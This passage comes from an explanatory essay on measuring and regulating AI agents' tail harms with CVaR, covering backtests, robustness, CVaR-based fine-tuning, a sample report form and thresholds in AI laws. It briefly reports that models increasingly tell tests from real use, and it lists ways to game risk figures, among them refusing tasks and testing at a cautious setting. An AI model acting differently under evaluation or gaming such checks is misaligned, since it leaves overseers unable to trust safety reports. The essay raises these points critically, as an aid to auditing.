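The test detects larger losses better than it detects a change in the tail's shape. In one of Acerbi and Szekely's simulations, every loss was 22% larger than the model predicted. Their test detected this 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the usual count of VaR99 exceedances. In another simulation, the tail was heavier than predicted but the variance was the same, and the two detection rates were only 8% and 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. A test based on where each loss ranked in the predicted distribution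 detected the heavier tail 19% of the time, but it requires the whole distribution.

Acerbi and Szekely later adopted a stricter definition in *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), under which a backtest may use only the reported statistic and the outcomes. CVaR is not backtestable in this sense, so a developer who publishes CVaR should also publish VaR at the same level. Otherwise the auditor doesn't know which later runs belong in the tail.

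*Multinomial VaR backtests* proposes checking reported figures indirectly, by counting how often losses exceed VaR at each of several levels. It finds that the test needs at least four levels to detect faulty models better than simpler counts do. The method suits auditors who can see how many incidents reached each severity but not the exact losses.

### How many tail events a test needs

Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, estimated how much data it takes to catch an understated CVaR. They used a test that works like a series of bets against the reported figures. For each later run, the auditor calculates

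e = max(L − VaR, 0) / ( α × (CVaR − VaR) )

which averages at most 1 if VaR is right and CVaR is not too low. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a share λ of it on each run, which multiplies the money by 1 − λ + λe. If the reported CVaR is too low, the money tends to grow, provided the stakes are small enough. The auditor can check the total after every run and reject the figure as soon as it passes a threshold.

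In the simulations, the reported VaR was correct, but the reported gap between VaR and CVaR was half its true size. When VaR is zero, as VaR95 is for the thousand-run agent, this makes the reported CVaR half its true value. With a threshold of 3.5, which gave false alarms in about 3% to 4% of tests, the auditor needed 35 to 48 tail events to have an 80% chance of catching the error. That is roughly 700 to 900 runs for CVaR95 and 3,500 to 4,800 for CVaR99. A threshold of 20 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the auditor keeps checking, but the auditor then needed 61 to 76 tail events for CVaR95.

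Checking the thousand-run agent takes far more runs, because so much of its harm comes from one kind of loss. Suppose the developer's loss table is right except that it lists the chance of a million-dollar loss as about 1 in 4,200 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The reported CVaR95 is then half the true value. An auditor who counts million-dollar losses and accepts a 5% false alarm rate needs about 7,000 runs for an 80% chance of catching the error. The worst 5% of those runs contains 350 outcomes, but only about seven are million-dollar losses.

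### Whether one run should be able to change the figure

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) examined how much a risk figure changes when an analyst adds one observation. Its example was a bank's portfolio with 1,000 loss scenarios, a VaR99 of $8.9 million and a CVaR99 of $9.3 million. Adding one loss barely changes VaR99, however large the loss is. CVaR99 keeps rising with the size of the added loss, and a $20 million loss would raise it by about 12%.

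The effect is much stronger for the thousand-run agent, whose CVaR99 would rise from $145,000 to about $1.14 million after one extra run at the cap.

Cont and colleagues call an estimate robust if small changes in the loss distribution change it only slightly. They show that robustness conflicts with subadditivity. Among measures that are weighted averages of percentiles, only the spectral ones are subadditive, and their usual estimates are not robust. They conclude that the traditional case for coherent measures should be reconsidered.

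Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that this definition is too strict. Two distributions can count as close even if their tails are completely different, so a measure that is robust in this sense must be almost insensitive to the tail. Even the ordinary mean is not robust by this definition. They propose an index of robustness that runs from zero to infinity, so that measures classed as "not robust" under the older definition can be compared. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) objects instead that robust measures always allow pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals".

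The reply is more convincing for reporting harm, because a tail figure has to be sensitive to extreme losses. But when a single entry can determine the figure, a developer may be tempted to remove that entry.

### Ways to make a figure look good

Each change below makes the thousand-run agent look safer without making it more careful. The estimate falls in the first five rows, and only the upper limit falls in the last row.

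| Change | Effect | Would later runs expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the million-dollar run as a glitch | CVaR95 falls from $30,500 to $10,500 | Yes, once enough such losses recur |
| Run the whole test three times and publish the lowest result | CVaR95 is about $10,500 or less in most cases | Yes, once enough large losses occur |
| Report the worst 5% instead of the worst 1% | The headline figure falls from $145,000 to $30,500 | No, since both figures are correct |
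| Refuse a random half of tasks | CVaR95 falls to $15,250 | No, if the agent refuses as often in use |
| Add 1,000 easy tasks on which the agent does no harm | CVaR95 falls to $15,250 | Yes, if real tasks are harder |
| Assume a cap of $1,000,000 without enforcing it | The upper limit falls from $630,000 to $105,000 | Yes, as soon as one run costs more |

A developer can repeat the test until it shows no million-dollar loss, because 37% of tests contain none. With three attempts, the chance of at least one such test is 75%. An auditor can prevent selective reporting by requiring the developer to register each test before running it.

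Backtests can't detect a conveniently chosen tail fraction or a high refusal rate, because the reported figure is accurate in both cases. To spot these, a reader needs the loss table and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

Reversing these changes makes a figure look worse. A developer who adds difficult tasks, searches for attacks or assumes a high cap will report more risk than a careless competitor with the same agent. Therefore, ranking developers by their own figures rewards lenient testing unless someone else chooses the tasks.

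### When CVaR is also the training target

Developers can train a model to reduce the same tail figure that they later report. Models usually learn by minimizing their average prediction error, but they can minimize the CVaR of their errors instead. *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) examines whether this makes a model's stated probabilities more reliable. A model is calibrated if, for example, events that it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

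Their analysis starts from an identity, which in terms of the tail fraction α is

CVaR = mean + (1 − α) × (average in the tail − average in the rest)

They split each average into a calibration error and a second error that reflects how well the predictions separate different cases. They conclude that CVaR improves calibration in the tail but worsens it elsewhere, because the errors outside the tail appear with a minus sign.

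The identity supports a weaker conclusion, that training on CVaR doesn't reward a model for worse predictions outside the tail but doesn't penalize it for them either. This is because the errors outside the tail also contribute to the mean, and the two contributions cancel exactly. In Verma and colleagues' simulation of a rare disease, the calibration error for patients with the disease was 21.1% under ordinary training and 7.5% under CVaR training, and the error for the whole population also fell, from 6.4% to 3.7%. They still doubted that CVaR was suitable for training general-purpose language models, and suggested using it to fine-tune models for particular safety-critical tasks.

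*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to fine-tune a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. An earlier method trained a model for one fixed tail fraction. In each round of training, the model writes several responses to each prompt at a randomly chosen tail fraction. A reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the responses, and the method subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A small network learns the score below which the worst share of responses falls, and training focuses on those responses.

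The tests used models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each tail fraction. Building the tail fraction into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt.

Developers can also make a figure look good by testing a model at its most cautious setting and deploying it at a more relaxed one. The auditor needs to know which setting the test used and whether users can change it.

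The training target also differs from the CVaR of all responses. Liu and colleagues compute the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a $1,000,000 loss and the others cause no loss. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is $1,000, but the CVaR95 over all responses is $20,000. A developer could therefore reduce this average substantially while leaving a few very dangerous prompts in place.

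Using the same scorer for training and reporting is a more serious problem. Suppose a scorer recognizes every loss of the thousand-run agent except the million-dollar one. Before training, it gives a CVaR95 of $10,500, about a third of the true $30,500. If training then removes every loss the scorer recognizes, the reported CVaR95 falls to zero, while the true value falls only to $20,000. The agent is safer, but the reported figure omits all the remaining harm. More runs with the same scorer would still give zero, so an auditor needs a scorer that was not used in training.

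## Writing the report and setting a limit

To check a tail figure, an auditor needs the loss table behind it, the choices that shaped the table, and a list of what the test left out. A one-page form can hold all of this.

### A report form

This is the form for the thousand-run agent. The details of the test are as invented as the agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and population | One fixed version of the agent, on ordinary customer tasks in a test environment |
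| Unit of loss | One complete run |
| Harm scale | Dollars of damage before any recovery; benefits count as zero |
| Cap and its reason | $10,000,000, because payment software outside the model allows at most 100 payments per run of $100,000 each |
| Tail fraction | 5%, with 1% as a second figure, both fixed before the test |
| Sample size and tail count | 1,000 independent runs, with 50 in the worst 5% and 10 in the worst 1% |
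| Tasks refused | None |
| Mean loss | $1,525 |
| VaR | $0 at 95%, $10,000 at 99% |
| CVaR, point estimate | $30,500 at 95%, $145,000 at 99% |
| CVaR, upper limit with 95% confidence | $630,000 at 95%, $3.15 million at 99% (Gaffke's method) |
| Largest loss | $1,000,000, which supplies 66% of the CVaR95 estimate and 69% of the CVaR99 estimate |
| Chance of a loss above each threshold (upper limit in brackets) | $0: 4% (5.7%); $1,000: 1.5% (2.7%); $10,000: 0.5% (1.3%); $100,000: 0.1% (0.7%); $1,000,000: 0% (0.5%) |
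| Fitted model | None in the figures above; a power law would give a CVaR95 of about $125,000, or $366,000 with a cap of $100 million |
| Not tested | Hostile users, leaks of customer records, memory carried between runs, faults that hit many runs at once, later software updates |

The two CVaR limits are the same $31,500 limit on the mean multiplied by 20 and by 100, so they hold or fail together and count as one claim. The five threshold limits are a separate claim with its own 5% chance of error. A reader who relies on both claims has only 90% confidence that both hold, unless the developer calculates each at 97.5% confidence.

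Since the payment software doesn't cap the harm from leaked records, the $630,000 covers payment losses only.

### Why one CVaR is not enough

Systems with the same CVaR95 can have very different worst losses, as with the thousand-run agent and a steadier agent that also fails in 4% of runs but loses $38,125 each time. Each of the other summaries on the form also leaves something out.

| Summary | Thousand-run agent | Steadier agent |
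|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1,525 | $1,525 |
| Frequency and average severity | 4%, $38,125 | 4%, $38,125 |
| CVaR95 | $30,500 | $30,500 |
| CVaR99 | $145,000 | $38,125 |
| Worst observed loss | $1,000,000 | $38,125 |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

The first three rows don't distinguish the agents. Reporting both frequency and severity is still better than reporting only a count of incidents. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) cites a study of 22,075 incidents between 1971 and 2009, in which North American companies had 51.9% of the cyber incidents but some of the lowest average losses.

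The worst observed loss does distinguish between the agents, and readers can understand it without training. But it tends to rise with the number of runs, which favors developers who test less.

The exceedance probabilities in the last two rows are points on a curve. The full curve contains the most information, since a reader can use it to calculate the mean and the CVaR at any tail fraction. But two such curves can cross, as these do at $38,125, and someone choosing between the agents then needs a rule, such as CVaR, for weighing moderate losses against extreme ones.

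### What expected shortfall can miss

*Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall* (Koch-Medina and Munari, 2016) argues that financial rules based on CVaR, also called Expected Shortfall, can give a misleading picture of the tail and may not protect a company's creditors much better than VaR does. It also warns of regulatory arbitrage, where companies rearrange their business to satisfy a rule without becoming safer.

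An operator's gains can cancel its customers' losses in CVaR if the analyst enters the gains as negative losses. Suppose an agent loses $100,000 of its customers' money in 1% of runs and earns its operator $25,000 in all the others. The worst 5% of runs then consists of 1% that lose $100,000 and 4% that gain $25,000, so CVaR95 is exactly zero. Without the earnings it would be $20,000, although the customers lose the same amount either way. *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions* (2014) makes the same objection about insolvent companies, where an advantage to the owners would offset a disadvantage to creditors, who never receive that advantage.

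According to *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (2015), CVaR depends on gains whenever the chance of a loss is below the tail fraction. This is usually the case for a well-behaved AI system. The form removes this dependence by counting every gain as zero before averaging. The permitted CVaR must then be above zero, because a limit of zero would exclude any system that ever does harm.

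Safety standards make a similar distinction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, a general standard whose definition of risk includes opportunities, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI. Counting gains as zero is harder to defend when the people who bear the harm also receive the benefit, as with patients who accept a small risk for a better chance of recovery.

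The other weakness is the averaging inside the tail, and Munari later helped to develop an answer to it. Burzoni and colleagues start with two normally distributed losses, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a CVaR99 of about 1.33, but the worst 0.25% of outcomes averages 1.39 for the first and 1.55 for the second. Their solution is to set limits at several tail fractions at once and report the largest excess over any of them:

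adjusted CVaR = the maximum over α of { CVaR at tail fraction α − limit at tail fraction α }

Suppose a regulator permits an average loss of $50,000 over the worst 5% of runs, $200,000 over the worst 1% and $600,000 over the worst 0.1%. On the point estimates, the thousand-run agent easily meets the first two limits, but its CVaR99.9 of $1,000,000 exceeds the third by $400,000. This excess is the adjusted figure, the extra deposit per run that would make the agent acceptable.

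If every loss doubled, this figure would rise to $1.4 million, 3.5 times as much. Burzoni and colleagues prove that their measures are always convex but coherent only when they reduce to an ordinary CVaR. This lack of coherence is an improvement for anyone who thinks a doubled catastrophe is more than twice as bad.

They also applied a version with two limits to daily losses of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ stock indices. It matched CVaR95 most of the time but was visibly higher during the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

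The drawback is that the smallest fraction needs a lot of data. With 1,000 runs, the upper limit on CVaR99.9 is the $10 million cap, and a developer would need about 3,000 harmless runs to bring the limit below the cap.

### Turning the figure into a decision

A regulator can set a level, for example a CVaR95 of $100,000 per run, and accept an agent only if its upper limit is below that level. If the upper limit has 95% confidence, an agent whose true CVaR95 is above $100,000 passes at most 5% of the time. The thousand-run agent fails because its upper limit is $630,000. Even if the payment software capped each run at $1,000,000, the agent's upper limit would be $105,000 and it would narrowly fail.

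Comparing the point estimate with the level would be much less safe. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million. Its true CVaR95 is $200,000, but there is a 90% chance that a test of 100 runs shows no harm, in which case the estimate is zero and the agent passes. Developers would also benefit from running shorter tests, because ten runs are even more likely to show no harm. Under the upper-limit rule, no agent with a $10 million cap can pass after only 100 runs.

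An agent that fails isn't necessarily dangerous. The regulator can call it unacceptable only if a lower limit on its CVaR is above the level. If the level falls between the lower and upper limits, nobody knows yet whether the agent is acceptable, and the developer has to test more or reduce the possible loss.

### What the rule costs a developer with few tests

The table shows what a developer can achieve with a test in which no run causes harm. The last column gives the largest cap per run at which the agent would still meet the $100,000 level.

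| Harmless runs | Upper limit on CVaR95, cap of $10 million | Largest cap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 100 | $5.9 million | $169,000 |
| 300 | $2.0 million | $503,000 |
| 1,000 | $598,000 | $1.67 million |
| 6,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |

If each run costs $50 to carry out and score, passing with the full $10 million cap costs $300,000. A large company could easily pay this, but a start-up might not be able to. The cost is also the same whether the agent will serve ten customers or ten million.

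A good agent can also fail the test. Suppose an agent's true CVaR95 is $10,000, a tenth of the permitted level, because it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $10 million. It still has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once in 6,000 runs, and so failing the test. A developer could instead plan a test of about 9,500 runs that allows one harmful run, which this agent would pass 92% of the time. The developer has to choose between these designs in advance, because extending a failed test of 6,000 runs would give the agent a second chance and raise the error rate above 5%.

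The last column of the table suggests a way to release the agent after less testing. A developer with 100 harmless runs could release it with a payment limit of $169,000 per run, then raise the limit as harmless runs accumulate in monitored use. This works only while the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same. Each increase is another opportunity for error. If three stages share the permitted 5% chance of error equally, each needs about 37% more harmless runs than the table shows. Early customers still bear some risk, but the payment limit keeps it small while there is little evidence.

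### How banks and insurers use tail figures

Financial regulators have set limits on tail risk for decades. According to Burzoni and colleagues, the Basel Committee moved from VaR99 to CVaR97.5 for market risk mainly because VaR does not measure losses beyond its percentile. European insurers use VaR99.5 under the Solvency II rules, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR99. These rules apply to a company's whole portfolio, but applying the same measures to single runs of the thousand-run agent shows how much the choice of measure matters.

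| Rule | Measure | Thousand-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basel, before the change | VaR99 | $10,000 |
| Basel, after the change | CVaR97.5 | $60,400 |
| Solvency II | VaR99.5 | $10,000 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | CVaR99 | $145,000 |

For banks, the change made little difference to the size of the figure. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that CVaR97.5 is only 0.5% higher than VaR99 for normally distributed losses, and 11% higher for a heavy-tailed distribution with a tail index of 3. For the thousand-run agent, CVaR97.5 is six times VaR99. A regulator therefore can't assume that two measures that give similar figures for bank portfolios will also do so for AI harm.

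The new figure is also less precise when tails are heavy. At a tail index of 3, it needs 1.6 times as many observations as VaR99 for the same relative precision, and the two need the same number only at an index of 6. Danielsson and Zhou object that banks commonly use samples so small that the forecasts are almost indistinguishable from noise. This is a good reason to base acceptance on an upper limit.

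Unlike an accept-or-reject rule, bank capital rules let a riskier bank keep operating if it holds more capital. Majumdar and Pavone's deposit would do the same for robots, which makes sense for damage that money can repair. It is less adequate for deaths and injuries, since a bigger deposit only pays for the harm. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer, such as insurance, out of their account of mitigation.

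An insurer that covers many users of one AI agent could use a single-run figure to help set a premium, but its reserve depends on the CVaR of its total payouts, which the form doesn't contain.

### Thresholds in AI laws and codes

AI laws define catastrophe by the size of the harm. *California SB 53* (2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

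New York now uses the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an earlier threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares, including the developer's own, as property damage.

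These laws set a level of harm on the form's exceedance curve but don't set a permitted probability of reaching it. A 1% chance of a billion-dollar loss is 10,000 times as high as a one-in-a-million chance, and the words "foreseeable and material" don't settle which of them is too high. An advantage of the thresholds is that nobody has to put a price on a life to use them.

The single-incident condition excludes a lot of harm. A million independent runs of the thousand-run agent would cause about $1.5 billion in damage without any one incident costing more than $1,000,000. If a shared fault caused the same total in one morning, the damage might count as a single incident, but the law would still apply only if the agent's conduct was on the list.

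The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a tail report. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a one-word score such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution, so a CVaR with its exceedance curve would fit but isn't required.

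Signatories also sort risks into tiers, which they must define at least partly by what the model can do. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. An upper confidence limit could supply the part of that margin that covers sampling error. It would not cover the other uncertainties on the Code's list, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities or safeguards that someone gets around.

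The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the thousand-run agent, five random runs would all be harmless 82% of the time. A separate clause requires any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which for a tail figure are the worst ones. A developer who reports CVaR should therefore routinely attach the full logs of the most harmful runs.

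None of these three texts requires a CVaR. The two state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but do not specify a format.

Nobody can calculate a loss rate from the incident reports either, because neither law requires them to include the amount of damage or the number of uses. Both laws specify four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

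### What developers report now

Most developers' reports describe what a model can do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes current practice as comparing test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk. This comparison can't give a CVaR because it includes neither the probability nor the size of a loss. It can still help developers decide when to add safeguards, particularly against harms that nobody has seen yet.

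The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Data for tail figures are scarcer. The report finds that individual cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but systematic evidence on how common and severe they are remains limited. It also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

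A survey by MIT FutureTech may be the nearest thing to a published exceedance curve. MIT FutureTech asked experts to distribute 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. Adding the points from the most severe level down gives the experts' average estimate of how likely harm is to reach or exceed each level. Calculating a CVaR from these estimates would require assigning a loss to each level, and the result would still be an average of opinions. But the survey covers harms that developers cannot test safely, and its format would suit the field of the form for which there is no test data.

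The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends quantitative estimates for the AI risks that analysts can model, and systematic qualitative modeling for the rest. It points out that numbers also show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. In the thousand-run example, halving either the frequency or the size of every loss reduces CVaR95 to $15,250. The threshold probabilities on the form would show which had changed.

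### Who should choose the level

Under the two state laws and the Code, developers write their own thresholds or acceptance criteria. They know their systems best, but they profit from lenient limits, while much of the harm may fall on other people. Bank supervisors set the tail fraction for the banks they oversee. An AI regulator should likewise set the tail fraction, the confidence level and the maximum permitted CVaR, and publish them before developers start testing. Developers can then decide whether to meet the limit with more test runs, better system behavior or a lower cap.

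Statisticians can work out how many tests each level would require, but how much harm strangers should have to bear is a political question. Burzoni and colleagues offer a way to set the limit without picking an arbitrary dollar figure. The regulator chooses a benchmark loss and requires the system's CVaR to be no higher than the benchmark's at every tail fraction. Burzoni and colleagues prove that a system meets this requirement exactly when every risk-averse person would prefer its losses to the benchmark's.

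For many AI systems, a natural benchmark is a person doing the same job. With the invented prices used earlier, Waymo's cars meet this standard because their CVaR is lower than human drivers' at every tail fraction. The comparison requires good records of the losses people cause, which exist for driving but not for most office work.

A human benchmark can also be too lenient for software, because copies of one agent are more likely than clerks to fail together. The regulator should therefore apply the benchmark to the fleet's total losses as well as to the losses from a single run.
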